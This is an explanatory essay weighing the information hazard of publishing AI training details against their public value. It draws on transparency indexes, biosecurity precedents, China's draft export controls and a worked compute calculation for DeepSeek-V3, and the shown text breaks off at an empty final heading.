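# Which AI training details are risky to publish and which the public needs

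## The parts of a training run and what developers publish about them

Developers train large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text well and performs tasks the way they intend. In 2020 OpenAI, which later launched ChatGPT, published a paper that described most of this process for its best model. The leading developers now withhold most facts about how they train, citing competition and safety. Regulators, auditors and independent researchers want some of these facts so that they can check whether companies obey the law and whether their safety claims are true. These interests conflict more over some details than others.

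### One training run, in order

Developers begin by gathering data. They crawl the public web, license archives from publishers, pay people to write examples, draw on their users' conversations and, increasingly, use synthetic data, which is text generated by existing models. They filter this material, remove duplicates and split it into tokens, the words or pieces of words in which they count text. They also choose the data mixture, which is the proportion of each kind of material, such as web pages, computer code and mathematics.

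The architecture is the layout of calculations that turns a model's input into a prediction. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones used for a single token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

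Engineers train many small models before they commit a large cluster of chips to the full one. These test runs help them choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix in advance, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between corrections). Engineers also plot the small models' errors against their size, data or computation and fit a curve through the points. This curve, called a scaling-law fit, is an equation with measured constants that predicts the error of a far larger model. Test runs also show which new methods are worth adopting. If a changed architecture reaches the same performance with half the computation, it has a compute multiplier of two.

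The main run, or pre-training, uses a cluster of thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The model predicts the next token of a passage, the program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats across trillions of tokens. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Chips never reach their theoretical top speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of that speed they reach is called utilisation. A chip rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second that performs 400 trillion has a utilisation of 40 per cent.

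After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code works. Developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

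Few companies have revealed how the cost divides among these stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reprints a statement from IBM that puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for hyperparameter searches, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. The final pre-training run, which outsiders usually ask about, therefore took a fifth of the money. Writer, which sells models to businesses, reported a very different split: about $6 million of a total of $7 million to $8 million went on computation, and around $1.5 million on research and development. Both models are cheap by the standards of the largest developers, whose own proportions are unknown.

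### Aggregate figures and recipes

The basic distinction is between aggregate figures and recipes. An aggregate figure is a single total that describes a run, such as its computation, token count, or number of parameters or chips. A recipe is the set of choices that turn computation into capability, including the data mixture, architecture, training methods, hyperparameters and scaling-law fits.

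If a developer announces that a run took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a competitor can estimate what the run cost. The competitor still has to find a good data mixture, settings that keep a very large run stable, and tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. Two teams that use the same amount of computation can end up with models of quite different ability. If the developer had instead published its data mixture and scaling-law fit, the competitor could have skipped some of the test runs that produced them.

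Several details fit more than one category. Parameter count is an aggregate figure, but it is also a design decision, because comparing it with the token count shows how the developer divided its computation between a bigger model and more data. The total token count is an aggregate figure too, but breaking it down by domain gives the data mixture. Energy use is a by-product of the run, but someone who knows how much power the chips draw can use it to work out the amount of computation. This is combination inference, the working out of an undisclosed fact from several disclosed ones, and it means that a figure's sensitivity depends partly on what else has been disclosed.

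### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 contained facts of both kinds. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) recall in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review of the model family, that OpenAI presented GPT-3 as a model with 175 billion parameters that could read 2,048 tokens at a time. The GPT-3 paper also included a table of data sources with each one's share of the training mixture, the learning rates and batch sizes for eight model sizes, and the total computation. OpenAI did not release the weights, which are the finished parameter values, but a well-funded team could still use the paper as a set of instructions.

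OpenAI broke with earlier practice in March 2023, in its technical report on GPT-4. It described the model only in outline, as a network of the usual "transformer" type, pre-trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It gave no details of the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the training computation, the construction of the dataset or the training method, citing both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. The withheld details included both aggregate figures and recipes, and OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which item. It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

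After that, developers came to write more about how a model behaves and less about how they made it. Afridi and colleagues credit the GPT-4 report with setting the pattern of publishing benchmark results, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. They also find that OpenAI split the documentation of later models among system cards (safety documents that accompany a release), product pages and release notes, and that it shared less technical detail for research even as the models were used for more kinds of work.

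### What developers publish now

The most systematic measure of this change is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a disclosure worth one point or none. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. The companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

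Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what the researchers call "upstream" matters, the resources used to build a model. They are a convenient list of the details that developers might publish.

| Group (number of indicators) | Details | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | Methods of obtaining data; largest public, licensed, user, human-made and synthetic sources; crawler and opt-outs; notice to users; payments for licensed data; instructions to data workers and their conditions; purpose of synthetic data | Mostly the origins of the data; the instructions and the purpose of synthetic data belong to the recipe |
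| Data processing (3) | Methods of filtering and cleaning, their purpose and how the developer carries them out | Recipe |
| Data properties (5) | Total size; make-up by language and by domain; outside access; enough description to rebuild the dataset | Size is an aggregate figure; the rest is mostly recipe |
| Compute (9) | Computation for the final run, and with experiments included; duration; chips; provider; energy, carbon and water; division of computation among teams | Mostly aggregate figures and by-products |
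| Methods (3) | Stages of training; objective of each stage; code | Recipe |
| Other resources (2) | Cost; organisation chart | Cost is an aggregate figure; the chart is neither |

The catalogue omits parameter count and architecture, which the Index lists elsewhere, among the properties of the finished model. The Index has no indicator specifically for hyperparameters or scaling-law fits, though a company that released its full training code would reveal many of its settings. These omissions matter here because they include some of the details that most directly explain how to build a model.

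The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the Index itself. The researchers replaced 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. Fewer of the companies approached also agreed to submit their own reports, in which they can disclose things they have never published. The share was 30 per cent, against 74 per cent the year before, according to the Index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, as the researchers note in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

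The companies earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points on average, and did worst on the properties of their training data, at 15 per cent. Eight of the 13 disclosed nothing in that group, not even the total size of the data. They averaged 26 per cent on computation, and much of that came from naming their chip supplier, which is easy to do. Only IBM and Writer stated how much computation the final run used. Wan and colleagues point out that developers disclose the least about computation for the models that probably used the most, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, scored zero on both data properties and computation, but each earned 80 per cent of the points for describing the safety measures built into its model.

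Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons companies disclose so little: copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and companies may regard their heavy investment in computing as their main competitive advantage. But they also observe that IBM earned all 34 upstream points, and conclude that a company's own choice matters more than circumstances common to the industry. IBM's example only partly supports that conclusion, because a company that sells $10 million models to businesses gives away much less by describing them than one racing to build the most capable model.

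The 2025 edition remains the latest, and it covers models that were current in May of that year. Documents from 2026 show the same pattern, with one exception. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training has three short paragraphs, which mention diverse datasets and filtering, explain reinforcement learning in terms that would fit any reasoning model, and discuss the comparison of test scores. Neither this section nor the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a figure for parameters, tokens or computation, though the post includes many other numbers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by European law, gives a little more detail. In it, OpenAI ticks a box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on offer, and lists the kinds of source it used, but not their proportions.

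The exception is the number of chips. OpenAI withheld hardware details in 2023, but at Astra's launch it volunteered that it had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, repeated the figure in an interview, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted a similar one online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The number of chips is not enough to work out how much computation the run took, which also depends on its length and on utilisation. Still, OpenAI evidently saw more to gain than to lose from publishing the number, though it did so in publicity and not in the section of the system card where a reader would look for it.

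Anthropic is no more forthcoming. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training in about a page, under safety measures.

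Companies that release their weights for anyone to download usually don't explain how they produced them either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla does cite a fuller release by a public consortium in Switzerland, which published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

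OpenAI's two reasons in 2023 for withholding training details both assume that publishing them would help others replicate the model, which means building one of comparable ability without access to the original's weights. If a detail would not help anyone do that, withholding it protects neither a company's lead nor, on this argument, the public. The first question about each item in the catalogue is therefore how much publishing it would speed up replication, and for whom. That speedup is the main part of the item's information hazard, the risk that arises from spreading true information. The second question is who outside the company needs the detail, and what they could check with it that they cannot check now.

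## How to judge the risk and the public value of a training detail

Scientists and governments had to decide which true facts were too risky to publish long before AI developers began withholding training details. Philosophers, biologists and computer security researchers have each developed ways to decide, and in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its own rules for AI. Each of these approaches only partly fits training details.

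### Harm to a firm and harm to the world

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues more than thirty ways true information can do harm, sorted by how the information travels and by the kind of harm. Four of the ways it travels matter for training details. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. Sometimes proof that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something public that an adversary might otherwise overlook. A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person making it.

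A data mixture is mainly a data hazard. Every developer knows that training combines web pages, code and mathematics, so the general idea is no use to a rival, but the exact proportions could save it some test runs. A scaling-law fit shows that a model's error falls predictably as the model grows, which is common knowledge and adds no risk when repeated. But the fit also includes constants that one developer measured on its own data and architecture, which its competitors lack.

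Publishing that a training run used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gives readers almost no instructions for repeating it. It can still pose an idea hazard, because readers learn that a run of that size works and that somebody thought it worth paying for. They also learn something about the developer's budget and ambition, as they did from OpenAI's chip count for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can use models of technology races to study whether such signals push rivals to spend more.

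Bostrom lists the types of harm separately. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor grows stronger by learning something, and an intellectual property hazard is the special case in which one firm obtains another's know-how. An enemy hazard arises when the party that learns is hostile. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing.

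If OpenAI's data mixture became public and Google used it to improve Gemini, OpenAI might lose customers, and those customers might be better off. If a hostile state used it to build a model for cyberattacks, people outside the industry would suffer. If every laboratory used it, and dangerous capabilities arrived some months before anyone had defences, the harm could be widespread. Lost sales give only OpenAI a reason to keep the mixture secret. The company's GPT-4 report did not separate commercial harm from harm to the public.

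The two kinds of harm often occur together. A recipe that saves a competitor six months also brings forward whatever the competitor builds, so a detail's commercial value is a rough guide to how much it would speed up the field. It is a poor guide for facts that would embarrass a company but do little to help its rivals. Bostrom also counts embarrassment as a hazard and notes that damage to a firm's reputation can cost it billions of dollars. A list showing that a developer had trained on pirated books would bring the developer legal costs and bad publicity, but it would hardly help anyone train a model.

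Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a developer published every setting except one, for example, rivals would know which one to investigate. This is a reasonable argument for withholding whole categories of detail, though doing so also withholds harmless facts.

Bostrom's catalogue of hazards helps to identify a risk, but he did not try to estimate how common or serious each hazard is, or to weigh the hazards against the benefits of information.

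### Lists of risky experiments in biology

Biologists have tried to turn such concerns into a procedure. In 2004 a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published a report on dual-use research, meaning research that can be used both for good and to cause serious harm. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should prompt a review: those that would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, widen the range of species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon.

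Two bird flu studies posed a hard case in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 virus, which rarely spreads between people, so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods that would let others repeat the work. Health agencies and selected researchers would have received the full version.

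The plan failed because nobody could set up a channel for restricted access in time, and Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta. Many flu specialists also argued that surveillance teams needed the mutations to recognise dangerous viruses in the wild. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

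US policy has since focused on research before it begins. In May 2024, the White House issued rules under which institutions would compare proposed work with a list of microbes and toxins and a list of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility. Work that might produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic would get stricter review. In May 2025, a day before the rules took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days, and suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful.

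In all these versions, a researcher or committee compares a project with the list in much the same way. If it matches, experts weigh the benefit against the risk and then allow the work, attach conditions, or ask for changes. This method works only if reviewers can recognise the danger in a single project. In biology they often can, because a few mutations may be all that a skilled attacker lacks.

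Training details such as learning rates rarely enable harm directly. A better batch size or ratio of code to web text makes a training run somewhat cheaper or more stable. Any harm comes later, when many such improvements let someone build a capable model sooner, and that person misuses it or loses control of it. A reviewer would have to forecast this chain of events for each paper, and would nearly always find one paper's contribution too small to justify blocking it. A list of restricted details broad enough to address the combined effect would cover most of machine learning.

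There are exceptions, such as a recipe for one narrow and dangerous ability. A paper that showed which virology data make a model better at designing pathogens would closely resemble a listed experiment, and biosecurity experts could review it as one. Two lessons from the H5N1 affair also apply to ordinary training details. To share a fact with vetted readers only, authors need a channel that someone has already built, and they cannot take back what an audience has heard.

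### Who gains from publication

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find in software, after giving the maker time to write a fix. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether this practice suits AI. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics argued, as security researchers had, that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

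Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the risk and value of publishing vary from field to field. The risk from attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it, a group the two describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone".

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch to every user automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publishing details of nuclear technology helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium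 but does not help anyone design a better bunker.

They think much of AI is more like the locks than the software, because people who misuse AI often exploit a social habit, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases.

For a scaling-law fit, the teams in the Goldilocks zone are those that have thousands of chips and competent engineers but have not run the small-model experiments themselves. The leading laboratories would gain little because they have their own fits, and a fraudster with a laptop cannot afford the multimillion-dollar training runs that a fit helps plan. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that scientific insight helps strong teams most, code helps weaker teams, and finished weights help those who cannot afford to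 train a model. Publishing training details without weights therefore mainly helps well-funded developers, including states.

Much like the centrifuge blueprint, the fit is of little use to defenders. Knowing the constants doesn't help a bank detect cloned voices. A description of the training data is more useful for defense, because researchers can search it for the causes of a model's biases or for test questions that ended up in the training data by accident. Security alone is a weak reason to publish most recipes.

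Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject deciding on the grounds that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, which developers can always claim. Their rule suits training details better than the biologists' lists do, because it accounts for the combined effect of many small disclosures.

Their analysis leaves out two things that are very important for training details. First, it covers deliberate misuse but not what they call structural risks, such as military instability as a technology spreads. Much of the harm from faster progress among competing developers is structural. Second, it sets aside every benefit of publication other than security, although they acknowledge that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories, without which nobody could hold the laboratories to account.

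### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted and prohibited exports. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) covers technologies for large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect.

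The ministries use aggregate figures to decide which models' core technology to restrict. Magazine journalist 荣 (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that a model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests: at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten for capability. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. The draft would also prohibit exports of core technology from models that developers trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

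The ministries use the parameter and FLOP totals to find sensitive models, but their concern is the technology behind those models. The totals have some accountability value because a journalist can apply the parameter test when a developer has published the count. Nobody outside can apply the FLOP test if the developer keeps its computation secret.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 expects the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to be exempt, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Companies that open-source a restricted technology in future would receive an automatic licence. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, its spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Officials therefore treat publication as irreversible and expect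 technologies to become less sensitive over time.

China's export controls also distinguish using a model from learning how it works. The Commerce Ministry spokesperson's test, reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through an app or a programming interface receives answers but no technology, so the controls do not apply.

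The lenient treatment of open-source release in China's draft export controls is hard to explain if the only aim is to prevent harm, because a company that posts its weights online gives foreigners far more than one that licenses a single method to a single buyer. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said the controls were only partly meant to prevent misuse, and presents them as a move in China's competition with Washington. The draft is therefore better evidence of what a government thinks it can control than of which details are dangerous.

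### The case for disclosure, and the suspicion of secrecy

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice on governing the most capable AI models. In their reply, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) find "systemic opacity in key areas" and favour requiring companies to publish information about their systems. They expect greater transparency to improve accountability, public trust and competition, although the same disclosure would count as a hazard to the competitiveness of the firm that had to make it.

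The reported information gaps are in how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of models after release. Only data acquisition concerns how a developer made its model, and describing the data sources would help a rival much less than revealing their proportions and the filters used. This supports the argument that firms could disclose much more without losing much of their lead. IBM's full marks for upstream disclosure in the Transparency Index suggest that the paperwork is manageable too. The remaining risk is mostly copyright lawsuits, which are serious for the company but not a danger to the public.

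Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators so that people other than the developer can test its statements. They call this principle "trust but verify", and do not expect publication alone to be enough. They also discuss thresholds for deciding which developers a rule covers, such as a number of FLOP or users. They consider these imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to revise the thresholds or replace the measure as technology changes.

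A harsher objection to secrecy is that developers profit from calling their trade secrets dangerous. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that people whose power comes from access to secrets naturally see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz argued that openness strengthens even a country's military, at least in peacetime.

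OpenAI gave this suspicion some support when it advertised its chip count for Astra, having earlier withheld such details partly for safety reasons. It may have decided that the risk was small, but it did not explain the change. Still, a safety claim that is convenient for a developer can be true, because a training recipe is valuable to its owner for the same reason that it would speed up others. The objection justifies asking developers to say who would gain what from each detail, but it does not justify assuming that nobody would gain anything.

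### Seven questions to ask about a detail

Four questions about hazard and three about public value follow from these sources.

| Question | Points to a low score | Points to a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: is it already known? | Published work contains it, or most rivals have found it | Few teams have it, and it is hard to discover |
| Hazard: how much time or computation does it save? | A few test runs at most | Months of work or a large part of a run's cost |
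| Hazard: who could use it? | Only teams that already have something as good | Able, well-funded teams that lack this one thing, including hostile ones |
| Hazard: can anyone recall it? | It goes only to vetted readers, or soon becomes obsolete | It is public and stays useful for years |
| Value: does a decision turn on it? | No rule, safety judgement or forecast would change | A legal duty or a safety claim depends on it |
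| Value: can anyone check it? | Outsiders must take the developer's word | Records, measurements or inspections can confirm it |
| Value: how wide an audience needs it? | One regulator or auditor | Researchers, courts, customers or voters |

The hazard scores cannot simply be added together, because the amount of computation a fact saves does not matter if everyone already knows it. The saving also depends on the size of the training run. A method that cuts computation by a tenth saves $1 million on a $10 million run and $100 million on a $1 billion run, so the same detail can be worth a hundred times more to one reader than to another.

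Publishing an important figure that nobody can check may itself do harm, because it lets a developer satisfy a rule merely by claiming to have done so. The number of people who need a detail affects how to disclose it more than whether to disclose it. If only a regulator needs it, the developer can share it in confidence, and the public loses little.

### A computation total, worked through

Suppose a developer has finished a training run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and published nothing about it. Outsiders have estimated the total to within a factor of two, at between 0.6 and 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so it is already partly known.

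The exact compute total would save a competitor little work. If the competitor had needed 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach the same performance, it would learn that the developer's methods were about twice as efficient as its own, a compute multiplier of two. That might prompt it to look for the improvement, which is an attention hazard, but it would not learn whether the gain came from data, architecture or something else. The total would reveal more if the developer had also published the type and number of its chips and the length of the run, because utilisation can be estimated from these figures together.

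Few organisations could act on the figure, because they would need enough money for a training run of similar size. Those with enough money probably have good estimates already. The developer could not make the figure secret again after publishing it, but it would matter less as larger runs followed.

The public value of the exact figure depends on the rule in question. Under China's draft, a computation total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> puts the model's core technology above the threshold. Outside estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so the exact figure is needed to tell which side the technology is on. If the model also had 2.5 trillion parameters, it would meet the draft's parameter test, and its computation total would not change the result.

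The regulator needs the precise compute figure and could check it against the developer's logs, chip records and electricity bills. Readers of a press release couldn't check it, and most of the public needs only to know roughly how large the run was and whether the rule applies.

Given these answers, the developer has a weak case for withholding the figure entirely. It could send the exact figure to the regulator and publish a rounded one. Rounding causes trouble only near a threshold. A run of 0.96 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for example, would round up to 10<sup>26</sup> and appear to reach a threshold of that size, so the developer would also have to state whether the run was below it.

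## What can be worked out by combining published totals

A competitor learns little about a developer's methods from a single total but may learn more by combining several. Google gave this as a reason for not disclosing how much computation it used to train Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its answers to the 2025 Transparency Index, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company wrote that this figure, along with the parameter count, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the architecture and summarise the training data. It added that "bad actors" could combine the numbers to work out further details, and that reverse engineering might expose security vulnerabilities.

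Other developers argued their case less carefully than Google. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with one stock sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property, and that for 33 indicators Amazon said only that it does not publish the information. Google's argument is specific enough to test using two equations that connect the main totals. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published nearly all the numbers these equations require for one of its models.

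### Two equations

The first equation counts the arithmetic that training a model requires:

Computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per active parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the program multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running sum. Working backwards through the network to find how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on each parameter takes about four more. The formula omits some smaller groups of operations, mainly comparisons between the tokens in a passage, which become substantial only when passages are very long.

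The second equation counts the arithmetic that the chips performed:

Computation = chips × time × top speed × utilisation

For example, 1,000 chips, each with a top speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second, perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

Regulators and companies use both equations. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models describe an architecture-based approach and a hardware-based one. Developers may use either if the result is accurate to within 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, warns in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies* that complex architectures make computation harder to estimate.

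Google endorses the method in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it helped to found. The Forum considers the first equation more precise. It advises developers to count every operation equally, however many digits the numbers have, and to leave out discarded versions of the model and operations repeated only to save memory. It accepts simplifications that change the total by less than 5 per cent.

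The two equations together contain seven quantities: computation, active parameters, tokens, chips, time, top speed and utilisation. Someone who knows all but one of the quantities in an equation can calculate the missing one. Chipmakers publish the top speed of each type of chip they sell, so it is rarely a secret.

### Working through DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released the model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. With these figures, the first equation gives the computation:

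6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is probably a slight underestimate, because DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, which takes extra arithmetic. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI development, gives a similar figure for DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. R1's total should be somewhat higher than V3's, because R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further.

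The second equation then gives the speed of each chip. Dividing the computation by 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, gives about 343 trillion operations per second. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same top speed for this kind of arithmetic, about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The utilisation was therefore about 35 per cent.

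That percentage depends on the precision of the numbers, because a chip can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less exact. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's top speed at 8 bits as 1,979 trillion operations a second. Measured against that speed, DeepSeek's utilisation was 17 per cent. Neither percentage is exactly right, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits and used greater precision for the steps that needed it.

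Leaving out utilisation causes a larger error. The Frontier Model Forum describes the hardware method as multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed, and does not mention utilisation. Applied literally to DeepSeek-V3, this method gives 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the 16-bit speed and 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the 8-bit speed. The larger figure is nearly six times the result of the first equation, and would put the model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level at which European law requires developers to assess systemic risks.

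A competitor could make some use of the utilisation figure. If it ran the same chips at 25 per cent of their 16-bit speed, it would learn that DeepSeek had done the same work in five-sevenths of the time, but not how. DeepSeek attributes its efficiency partly to a schedule that lets chips calculate while they exchange data. It explains that schedule in its report, but nobody could have worked it out from the totals.

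### What the computation alone would have suggested

If DeepSeek had published only its total of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a competitor could divide it by six to find the product of active parameters and tokens, but would not know whether the model was large and trained on little text or small and trained on a great deal.

To separate the parameter count from the token count, the competitor would need an assumption, such as the well-known rule of 20 training tokens per parameter from a 2022 scaling-law study by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under that rule, DeepSeek-V3 would have about 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek actually used 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the rule's ratio, so the estimate is too high for active parameters and too low for tokens, each by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). A company that copied the estimated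 design would have built a model that needed over four times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek's to produce each token.

Each further total removes one unknown.

| Figures published | What a competitor could calculate about DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Computation | The product of active parameters and tokens, but neither one separately |
| Computation and tokens | 37 billion active parameters |
| Computation, tokens and total parameters | About one parameter in 18 is active for each token |
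| Computation, chip type and chip-hours | 343 trillion operations per second for each chip |
| Chip-hours and number of chips (2,048) | About 54 days of pre-training |

Rounding makes these calculations less accurate. The Transparency Index requires only one significant figure, so DeepSeek could have met that standard by publishing 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 10 trillion tokens. A competitor would then have calculated 50 billion active parameters, about a third too many. If DeepSeek had also rounded its chip time to 3 million hours, its 16-bit utilisation would have appeared to be 28 per cent instead of 35.

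The two figures that Google named, computation and parameters, are enough to calculate the number of training tokens if a model uses all its parameters for every token. But Google disclosed in the same document that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a competitor would need the number of active parameters rather than the total. For example, putting DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters into the first equation would give 0.8 trillion training tokens, about an eighteenth of the true number.

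Publishing the total computation would not have completed the second equation for Gemini either. Google named its chip, the TPUv5p, and said it had used several groups of 8,960 chips, but did not give the number of groups or the length of the run. The total would not have revealed either figure, because twice as many chips running for half as long would have produced the same total.

Google's argument is therefore strongest against publishing the last figure needed to solve an equation. It does not explain why the company also withheld all the others, including computation, parameters, tokens, duration and the number of chips. Google could reply that a leak, a later paper or a new law could supply the missing number after it had published the rest. That is a good reason to decide on the figures together, but Google could still publish some of them.

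The security part of Google's argument is weaker. None of the seven quantities gives an attacker a way into a model or the computers that run it, and Google did not explain how any of them could. In its answer on total computation including experiments, Google called FLOP an increasingly flawed guide to a model's capabilities and risks, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. If so, a competitor gains less from knowing the total without knowing the methods.

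### What outsiders can estimate without the developer's help

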